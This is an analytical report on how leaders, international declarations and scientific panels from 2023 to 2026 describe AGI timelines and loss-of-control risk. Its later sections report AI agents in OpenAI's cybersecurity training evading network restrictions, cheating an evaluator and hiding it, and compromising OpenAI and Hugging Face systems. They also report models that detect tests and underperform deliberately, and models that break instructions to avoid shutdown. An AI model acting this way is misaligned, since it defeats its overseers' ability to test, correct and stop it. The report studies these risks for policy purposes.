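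The US government's website SI.gov shows how misleading the change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" can be. Its front page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. In 2024 that would have gone further than the race to AGI proposed by the US-China commission. Here it introduces policies that Trump had already launched as AI policies. The Genesis Mission is now the country's flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, and the plan to export American chips, models and standards is now "The American SI Stack".

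CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that Xi had agreed to the term "super intelligence" during his visit in September. Chinese official writing shows little sign of the term. Qing Yuan, writing seven weeks later, uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence (人工智能) throughout. In January, *People's Daily* had described superintelligence as a conscious being that might turn out "super-malevolent". A Chinese official who reads that Washington is racing to build superintelligence could understandably think it is trying to create such a being. American negotiators who want to discuss superintelligence will first have to explain what they mean by it.

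### Von der Leyen's date

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has quoted a warning about extinction from AI and given a date for advanced AI, but on separate occasions. In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, she read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, published less than four months earlier. She also proposed guardrails, shared governance and an international panel of scientists, but gave no timeline.

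At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". She concluded that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, so the EU needed a more flexible budget. She did not connect the forecast to any danger.

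After Ursula von der Leyen brought the AI forecast forward by a quarter of a century, researchers asked the European Commission for the evidence. Its officials pointed largely to public statements by the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. In November 2025 dozens of scientists and scholars of AI wrote to von der Leyen asking her to retract the claim. They objected that it repeated the marketing of companies that profit from such expectations, and that an official in her position should rely on independent research.

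The objection to the evidence was sound. The Commission could have cited surveys of AI researchers, whose results differ from the executives' forecasts and from one another, and told its audience how uncertain the date was. The forecast has held up better than the evidence cited for it. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score, but after the proofs of 2026 it would be hard to argue that AI got nowhere near human reasoning in mathematics. By Todd's scoring, a civil servant who listened only to the executives would have predicted the pace of progress better than one who ignored them. Nobody could have known that in May 2025, though, and the executives had the same incentive to be optimistic whether or not they were right.

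The Commission did not follow the sentence in the budget speech with a timeline of its own that could be compared with the forecasts requested from companies under the EU's code.

### Guterres and the United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, raised existential risk from AI earlier than most leaders. In June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, he told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and loudest from the people who had designed it. He said the world should take seriously their comparison of AI's risks to those of nuclear war. In July he told the Security Council, at its first meeting on AI, that the technology's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks ahead. In both speeches he attributed the warnings to developers and added only that governments should listen.

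In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspections of that kind go beyond almost anything in national laws, and some people in the safety community were asking for the same thing. He also asked countries to agree by 2026 on a binding treaty against weapons that kill without human control. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Qing Yuan concluded that international law was still poorly suited to restraining such weapons.

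Guterres set another deadline on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera. The one-year deadline is new, but he sought similar oversight in 2023. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for about eleven of the twelve months.

Guterres's deadline applies to governments and is not a forecast of AGI, though it suggests he thinks a slow negotiation would finish too late. He can say so partly because he has no AI industry to protect and no rival to overtake. For the same reason, his words show little about what member states accept, and they would have to agree to any treaty he calls for.

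### Dates without dangers, and dangers without dates

| Speaker | AGI or beyond? | A date? | A mechanism? | A severity? | A policy consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | No | None | None | Extinction, quoting the Statement | Guardrails, a panel of scientists |
| Guterres, June and July 2023 | No | None | None in detail | Existential, citing developers | An agency like the nuclear one |
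| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | Human-like reasoning | 2026 | None | None | A flexible EU budget |
| Zeng in *People's Daily*, January 2026 | Yes, both defined | None | Slightly wrong goals, amplified | Catastrophe, perhaps irreversible | Slow down a bit; an international body |
| Xi, July 2026 | No | None | Abuse; loss of human control implied | Not stated | Laws, monitoring, emergency response |
| Trump, September 2026 | Yes, as a name for all AI | None | Denied | A "hoax" | Encourage it |
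| Qing Yuan, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion" or "burst" | None, but "already" signs | Models slip constraints, goals diverge | A threat to human survival | Red lines; start with easy subjects |
| Trump, November 2026 | Yes, as a name for all AI | None | "Bad elements" | Not stated | Guardrails, no "robust regulation" |

None of these speakers gives a date for AGI and warns of catastrophe in the same text. Von der Leyen has come closest, doing so in separate texts twenty months apart. The safety community's sense of urgency comes from combining the two, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade calls for action now, while the same chance at some unspecified time can wait. A leader who combined them would have to explain why the government was not doing more, which may be why nobody has.

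Zeng is the only one of them to recommend slowing down, and he holds no government office.

### The singularity, mostly without the word

Officials have taken up the term "singularity" less than "AGI" or "superintelligence", but executives use it freely. In 2025 Altman published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the world was in the early stages of a singularity. Clark defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. His example is a system that proved an open conjecture in theoretical computer science on the third day of a run, with a computer checking every step, and then improved the result. People still have to work out what such results mean.

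That remark was made to an IMF audience, which doesn't mean the IMF endorsed it. The word does not appear in Qing Yuan's essay, Xi's remarks on risk or the reasons Trump gave for renaming AI. It probably sounds too much like science fiction or Silicon Valley for a head of state to use it seriously.

The idea of a singularity is more widespread than the word. Von der Leyen told the budget conference that nobody could foresee where innovation would be at the end of one budget cycle. Qing Yuan writes that the abilities of advanced agents are hard to predict with existing methods, and compares governance to aiming at a constantly moving target. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 asked whether the speed and direction of AI would exceed people's ability to foresee and control it, which is close to a definition of the singularity.

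Clark and the officials worry about different consequences. Clark worries that discoveries may pile up faster than anyone can understand them, even if every machine behaves perfectly. The Chinese texts are about governing, and von der Leyen's was about money. An official can accept that AI is becoming too fast to follow and conclude only that regulators need better monitoring and finance ministers need larger reserves.

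## Declarations negotiated between governments

A leader can give a warning in a speech without other governments' consent, but a joint declaration needs the consent of every government that signs it. Since November 2023, governments have negotiated a series of joint texts about AI, nearly all of them non-binding. The earliest had the gravest wording, which had almost disappeared by February 2026. Warnings about losing control of AI returned that autumn, in texts that neither the United States nor China signed.

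### How a phrase survives

The host of a summit usually circulates a draft some weeks ahead, and the other governments pass it round their ministries and propose changes. Diplomats put square brackets around disputed wording. If they can't find a compromise, they usually delete it, because the host wants as many signatures as possible. Leaders rarely rewrite the result. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every EU member state had voted to endorse a Paris summit's statement four days before the summit opened.

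Any government can remove a phrase from a negotiated declaration. If "catastrophic" appears in the final text, that is strong evidence that every signatory was willing to accept the word, but weaker evidence that they all believe it, since a delegation may have had no opinion or may have accepted it in exchange for something it wanted more. The absence of a phrase proves very little about what governments believe, because one objector among ninety is enough to remove it, and perhaps nobody proposed it.

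The phrase "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether a promise applies to it, and in UN practice "take note of" signals neither approval nor disapproval. Diplomats like to reuse phrases from earlier texts because everyone has already accepted them, so the removal of an old phrase is more informative than the absence of a new one. A government that cannot get the wording it wants may refuse to sign, and then the text is evidence only about the governments that signed.

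### From "catastrophic" to "potential security aspects"

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union as participants. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed this danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

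Those last ten words reappear in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, so a phrase from a non-binding declaration now guides courts in interpreting a statute.

The Bletchley Declaration discusses "frontier" models and does not mention AGI or give a date for it. The governments agreed on mild remedies. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write their own national policies, and they accepted that their approaches might differ.

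The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main texts, both reprinted in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that refers only to a broad range of risks. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a much more detailed statement. They used "severe risks", a weaker term than "catastrophic", but described how the harm could arise far more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model might help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. "Propensity" is an important addition because it covers what a model tends to do as well as what someone could make it do.

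China attended the Bletchley summit but did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, which included a passage about models escaping oversight. Whatever its reason for not signing, the idea was acceptable in an official Chinese document. Four months later TC260, the Chinese standards committee, published its own account of AI that copies itself and tries to take control.

The Seoul ministers also wanted to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, which France would host in February 2025.

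According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 58 states signed the Paris statement, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Their first priority was access to AI for countries that lack it. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", but they set no thresholds, and the only specific danger they undertook to address was the risk of AI "to information integrity", which roughly means misinformation.

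The omission seems to have begun with the organisers, so perhaps no delegation had to remove anything. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes discussions of risk at the summit as "not so much deprioritised as excised". A speaker told delegates in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

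Critics of the Paris statement sometimes exaggerated what had been lost. *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides by Knott, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark complaining that the statement ignored a consensus about smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley. The Bletchley consensus was about catastrophic harm from frontier models, and the text never mentions machines smarter than people.

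The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, apparently for opposite reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports Vice President JD Vance's warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a newspaper report reposted by Unique Tokens, cites an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The British minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the text offered too little clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A person close to the British government told the same newspaper that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile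 with her account.

A year later the British reason looked weaker still, because Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which contains even less on security. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration. The nearest thing to a warning is a remark that it remains important to deepen understanding of the "potential security aspects" of AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note of" the summit's products, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the text came out late on Saturday instead of on Friday. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI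 in New Delhi declaration* (2026) notes that the declaration stopped short of concrete commitments.

The simplest explanation for the shrinking declarations is that 90 governments can agree on less than 28 can, especially when the 90 include both Iran and the United States. The hosts' priorities also mattered, since France and India both used their summits to attract investment. The change of US president was another factor, and with only four summits to compare, these causes are difficult to separate.

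China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, though it expressed less concern about AI risks than their earlier domestic documents. China's framework had made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance, and the American AI Action Plan had called for testing frontier models for national security risks. Disbelief in such risks is therefore a poor explanation for the declaration's milder language.

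### The UN, the G7 and BRICS

The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, has the widest support of these declarations. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other countries backed the text (Mishra (2024), *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*), and the Assembly adopted it without a vote (catalogue entry for UN General Assembly (2024), *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*). According to the UN's summary, the American representative spoke of AI's "many existential challenges" when she introduced the text. Other countries did not have to agree to her speech. The resolution itself is about narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, and about reaching the UN's development goals for 2030.

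That July, China sponsored a second resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which also passed without a vote. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

That run of agreement ended in late November 2026, when the Assembly's economic committee passed a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), which gives 42 abstentions, names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and reports that the full Assembly will consider the draft in December. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said its supporters wanted a digital future that was not dictated by a few countries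 and corporations. The Russian broadcaster Vesti adds that the sponsors did not want chosen states or companies to monopolise AI.

EconoTimes presents the dispute as one about the UN's role in discussing AI. Catastrophic risk was not at issue. The draft leaves out military uses, and its human rights language would be familiar to European diplomats. Russia's sponsorship probably didn't help. The vote came within days of Guterres asking for a global framework on AI risks within a year. That deadline looks very short if the Assembly can't agree on who should host the discussion.

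The G7, a group of rich democracies, shifted its focus away from safety, as the summits had. In 2023 it agreed the code of conduct behind much of the EU's list of extreme dangers, but its leaders' statement of June 2025 was called AI for Prosperity. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites the statement as part of a wider Western retreat from safety. The Fudan researchers have a stake in this account because they contrast the retreat with China's conduct, but the summit texts support it.

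Leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted their own declaration on AI governance in July 2025. According to Yao et al., they rejected fragmented and duplicate institutions and insisted that the UN remain at the centre. This is mainly a position on who should govern AI, and a country could hold it regardless of when, or whether, it expected superintelligence.

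### What China proposes

China put forward its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, twelve days before the Bletchley summit. The initiative asks that AI be kept under human control, claims an equal right for every country to develop AI, and supports UN talks on an international institution to govern it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects passages like these as evidence that Beijing would negotiate. MIRI notes that China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The passages MIRI quotes from the initiative a few months later are milder, and the initiative is the written proposal that Chinese diplomats have to defend in talks.

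MIRI's case is reasonable but incomplete. China has asked for an international institution since 2023, and it accepted the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration. MIRI was looking for statements about coordination, however, so its memo does not show how much of China's programme concerns other matters.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it in 2026. Yao et al. describe it as a cooperation platform for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. They say it is meant to make governance fairer and more open, and they present it alongside China's open-source models, training programmes and help with digital infrastructure. They treat safety as a minimum requirement for everyone, and say that future governance must also address how to make AI "accessible, affordable and well-used" in more countries.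 The organisation could one day host talks on loss of control, but its members would be joining for computers and training.

### Why many governments put access first

Yao et al. explain the reasons most fully. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, and write the standards. Many developing countries lack infrastructure, pay a lot for access, and find that the models work badly in their languages. Yao et al. argue that without help, these countries may remain "data providers, market consumers, and rule adopters" for a long time. They call this an intelligence divide.

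Some governments are building or planning their own AI projects. Brazil plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years, and its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly attacked the big technology companies' monopoly. India is building datasets in more than 22 of its languages. South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to plan five AI centres in Africa for fields such as farming and health care.

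A government can do all this without thinking that extinction is unlikely. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part in both the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country with no frontier developer has little say over whether an American or Chinese company builds superintelligence, but it has some say over what it gets in return for cooperating, so its diplomats ask for things they might get.

The two aims do conflict over models that anyone can download. Malaysia's national AI platforms, for example, rely on open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, which worries people who fear engineered pandemics. A rule against publishing such models would harm Malaysia much more than the United States. Safety advocates who want such a rule will need to offer countries like Malaysia something in return, and none of the declarations from 2023 to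 early 2026 proposed terms for such an exchange.

### Autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal (reproduced in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Stanciuc counts 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

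The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and that scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They asked for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". No summit declaration had proposed a similar institution.

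The text also addresses access, saying that governments should act without widening the gap between countries and that every region should have the expertise and "trusted evaluation" needed to judge the technology. The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed. Their signatures suggest that these governments will accept strong language on control when the text also includes their interests, though the promise of access is still vague.

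The appeal went further than the summits partly because it was drafted differently. Its sponsors published a text and collected signatures, so a government that disliked mandatory testing could decline to sign but could not remove the requirement. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. All the companies likely to cross a threshold first are based in those six countries. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted instead to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

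France then produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together on 9 November. The signatories want a common way to evaluate frontier models, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks and "model misalignment, including loss of control". The same French presidency had hosted the summit 21 months earlier whose text mentioned only information integrity. Between two texts of similar authority, the French government changed its account of how AI could cause harm and moved towards the safety community's view. The change followed a summer of incidents in which models broke out of tests, which may have persuaded Paris more than the community's arguments did.

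The developers who signed promised mechanisms to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", so the promise covers models not yet seen outside the company. They also promised to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all parties promised to share warnings of serious incidents.

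The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The EU's code already requires more of its signatories than the Call does.

The published versions of the Paris Call differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" in a list of areas that need urgent results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same list without the word. Canada posted its version about an hour before France did, so the word may have been a late addition. In arms control, verification means checking that the other side is keeping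 its promises, and is often the hardest thing to agree on. The French version puts the word among the conclusions of the day's discussion, not the commitments.

The list of signatories also changed. Canada named six governments and ten companies on the first day. By 10 November, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

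| Text | Who accepted it | Gravest wording on risk | A deadline for work on risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; US and China both in | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; US in, China out | "Severe risks" | Proposals on thresholds before February 2025 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission; China in, US and Britain out | Risks "to information integrity" | None |
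| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations; US and China both in | "Potential security aspects" | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission; US and China out | "Serious risks to safety and security" | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments by the second day; US and China out | "Loss of control" | None |

### Thresholds instead of dates

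The four summit declarations and the two autumn texts give no date for AGI or any other level of AI ability. Governments would find it very hard to agree on a forecast, because one delegation might expect a superhuman AI researcher next year while another thinks the idea absurd, and either could reject the other's date.

The September appeal avoids this problem by using capability thresholds. If states agree to meet when a model can do a specified task, they needn't agree on when that will happen, and a government that expects it to take decades gives up little by signing. Someone still has to define the task. The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals ready by February 2025, but in November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call still had no shared limit.

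## Scientific panels that governments commission

Governments disagree about when AI will become dangerous, but they have agreed to ask scientists about it. Since 2023 they have commissioned the International AI Safety Report and a standing panel at the United Nations, and a conference organisation in Beijing has published a third report with a co-lead from Cambridge. The first two discuss loss of control at greater length than almost any law or declaration. Panels like these are also the main way the safety community's ideas reach official documents, because its members do much of the writing.

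A panel's wording is better evidence of governments' views when governments could change it. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, so oil exporters and island states have both accepted every sentence. No government has that power over the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel. The scientists can therefore include statements that diplomats would have deleted, but the governments that helped pay for the reports have not agreed to their contents.

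### The International AI Safety Report

Leaders at the Bletchley summit commissioned the report in November 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) coordinated the work and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The UK government called the interim edition, published in 2024, the first time that the international community had come together to build a shared scientific understanding of the subject. AISI's web page, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, lists "areas of disagreement in the field" among that edition's subjects. The first full edition came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

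More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with guidance from over 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who gave "technical feedback only", and the writers kept full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries as nominators, including China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The British institute supplies nine of the secretariat's staff, and the Crown owns the copyright. According to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, of any individual writer, or even of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

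The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It explained that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is highest, and that the UN's panel would cover broader concerns. The 2026 edition is therefore closer to the safety community's list of worries, but much of the change comes from dividing the work with the UN's panel.

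Bengio and colleagues write about "general-purpose AI", which they define as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and their executive summary does not mention AGI. They write that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau (for example, because data or energy runs short), continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically" (for example, if AI begins to speed up AI research). They call all three possibilities plausible and give no probabilities for them in the summary. For more specific descriptions of the future, they used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD.

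The last of those possibilities is recursive self-improvement, which the AI Futures group expects within about a year. A minister who reads the summary learns that experts consider it possible, but not whether one in twenty or half of them expect it. The writers would have found it hard to agree on odds, because they include two people from Forethought, a research group that studies an intelligence explosion, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and argues that human institutions will set the pace. They could all accept a list without odds, much as governments can all accept "as appropriate" in a declaration.

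The report defined loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also said that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

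### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues built the report around a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

This argument about timing doesn't depend on a date. A policymaker who is unsure whether the danger is two or twenty years off still has to decide how much proof to wait for, so the White House's 2016 reasoning, which relied on General AI being decades away, is harder to repeat. The argument also applies to any fast-moving technology, and it doesn't tell anyone which early measure to take. Someone who fears extinction could use it to argue for a halt, and a company could quote its first half against any new rule.

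Governments and companies can decide in advance what they will do if a particular piece of evidence appears. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions such "if-then" commitments and capability thresholds in a foreword to the 2026 edition. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of roughly this kind in 2025, though most such schemes remain voluntary. These commitments depend on testing whether a threshold has been crossed. If models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, a crossed threshold may go undetected and the agreed action would not be taken.

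The phrase soon spread to the UN, where its meaning shifted slightly. The UN's scientific panel wrote in July 2026 that policymakers need evidence to make decisions, but that it may be too late to make them by the time the evidence exists. The panel described the danger of waiting but not the other side of the dilemma, the danger of entrenching bad rules. Secretary-General António Guterres went further when he launched the panel's report, telling governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

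### A panel that the General Assembly appointed

The UN's panel grew out of a recommendation by the secretary-general's 39-member advisory body on AI, as Minkara explains for the UN's information centre in Washington. That body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and Guterres recommended 40 members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

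The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United Nations record shows that the vote, unusual for AI, was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States had asked for the recorded vote. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says it objected that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, welcomed the appointments. Uruguay, speaking for the group, regretted that a vote had been called.

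The panel includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, as well as two Chinese members and a Russian. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI and requires their work to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July, three months after its first meeting. The members describe the report as a broad consensus that no single member has to endorse in full. It covers much more than the International AI Safety Report, and discusses deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The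 panel was likely to discuss such problems because its members include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

The panel mentions AGI and superintelligence only in passing, as labels that people sometimes use for AI. It divides the future into a short, a medium and a long term without giving years for any of them, and it places "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an exponential acceleration of technology in the long term. Elsewhere, the panel notes that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which creates a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up progress. These passages are hard to reconcile. The report had 40 authors and was written in three months, so different people may have written them, and the panel apparently reached no consensus on how far off self-improvement is.

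The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as developers give AI systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage it. Loss of control comes first in the panel's list of nine consequences of AI agents. The panel also said that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In its concluding remarks on agents, it stated the aim that society should "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". The panel presents this as the purpose of better rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting, and proposes no limit on what companies may build, although the wording taken literally would satisfy many people who want a halt.

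### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The July report listed subjects for shorter "thematic briefs", including the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September and was instead about the behaviour of AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. Between May and July, the agents had got round restrictions on their network access, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's web page for the brief.

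In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, says that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson was that the way companies now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that agents may then break safety rules they know about and hide that they did so.

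The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it warned that uncertainty is not evidence that these systems will stay controllable. It made no recommendations but described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options.

Within seven months, Bengio chaired or co-chaired three official assessments of the same risk. The February assessment put loss of control beyond the capabilities of current systems, the July one cited laboratory evidence of models breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and the September one cited a real case. New events explain most of the change. The February report used evidence published before December 2025, and the incident came months after that deadline. The report is therefore an example of the evidence dilemma.

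In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says loss of control occurs when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The February definition also required that there be no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI's agents were stopped, so the incident does not meet the February definition, but it comes much closer to meeting the September one. Readers comparing the two documents could mistake part of the difference between them for a change in expert opinion.

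| Question | International report, February 2026 | UN report, July 2026 | UN brief, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI or beyond? | "General-purpose AI" in its summary | Both named in passing | The subject is AI agents |
| A date? | Three possible paths to 2030 | Short, medium and long term, without years | None |
| A mechanism? | AI operates outside anyone's control | Agents hide abilities and break instructions | Misaligned goal, capability and opportunity together |
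| A severity? | Uncertain, could be severe | "Catastrophic outcomes" possible | Extinction disputed among experts |
| A policy consequence? | No recommendations | Measurable human oversight, incident reporting | Options from other industries |

### What the critics of the brief object to

In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) attacked the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Their position was far from the safety community's. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

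The critics ask why the panel picked this incident first and treated it as a new kind of danger. In their view, OpenAI's system did what the company had set it up to do. They say OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They argue that the panel discussed the model's alignment at length when it should have discussed the company's conduct. They also think existing liability law justifies action without the need for a "scientifically contested catastrophic-risk narrative".

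Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel said that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group, and likened the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should take it as a record of intentions.

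The criticism of the language is fair, since "willingly" does suggest more than behaviour, but it matters less for the main finding. Guards need to know what an agent will do when somebody blocks its way, and an agent that reliably gets round restrictions and hides the fact is hard to control whether or not it intends anything. The liability argument holds for this incident, where the company is known and the damage was limited. The panel doubted that liability would work in larger cases, where it is hard to prove who caused the harm or the losses are too big for one firm to cover. Suing a company afterwards would do little about an irreversible loss of control.

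The two sides disagree most about extinction. According to Tucker and colleagues, the panel noted that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and said that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues see this as false neutrality that makes the fear seem respectable. A researcher at MIRI could make the opposite complaint, that the panel's wording makes a well-supported danger look like a matter of opinion. The panel can reasonably defend itself against both complaints, because specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament argued for four months and their median estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

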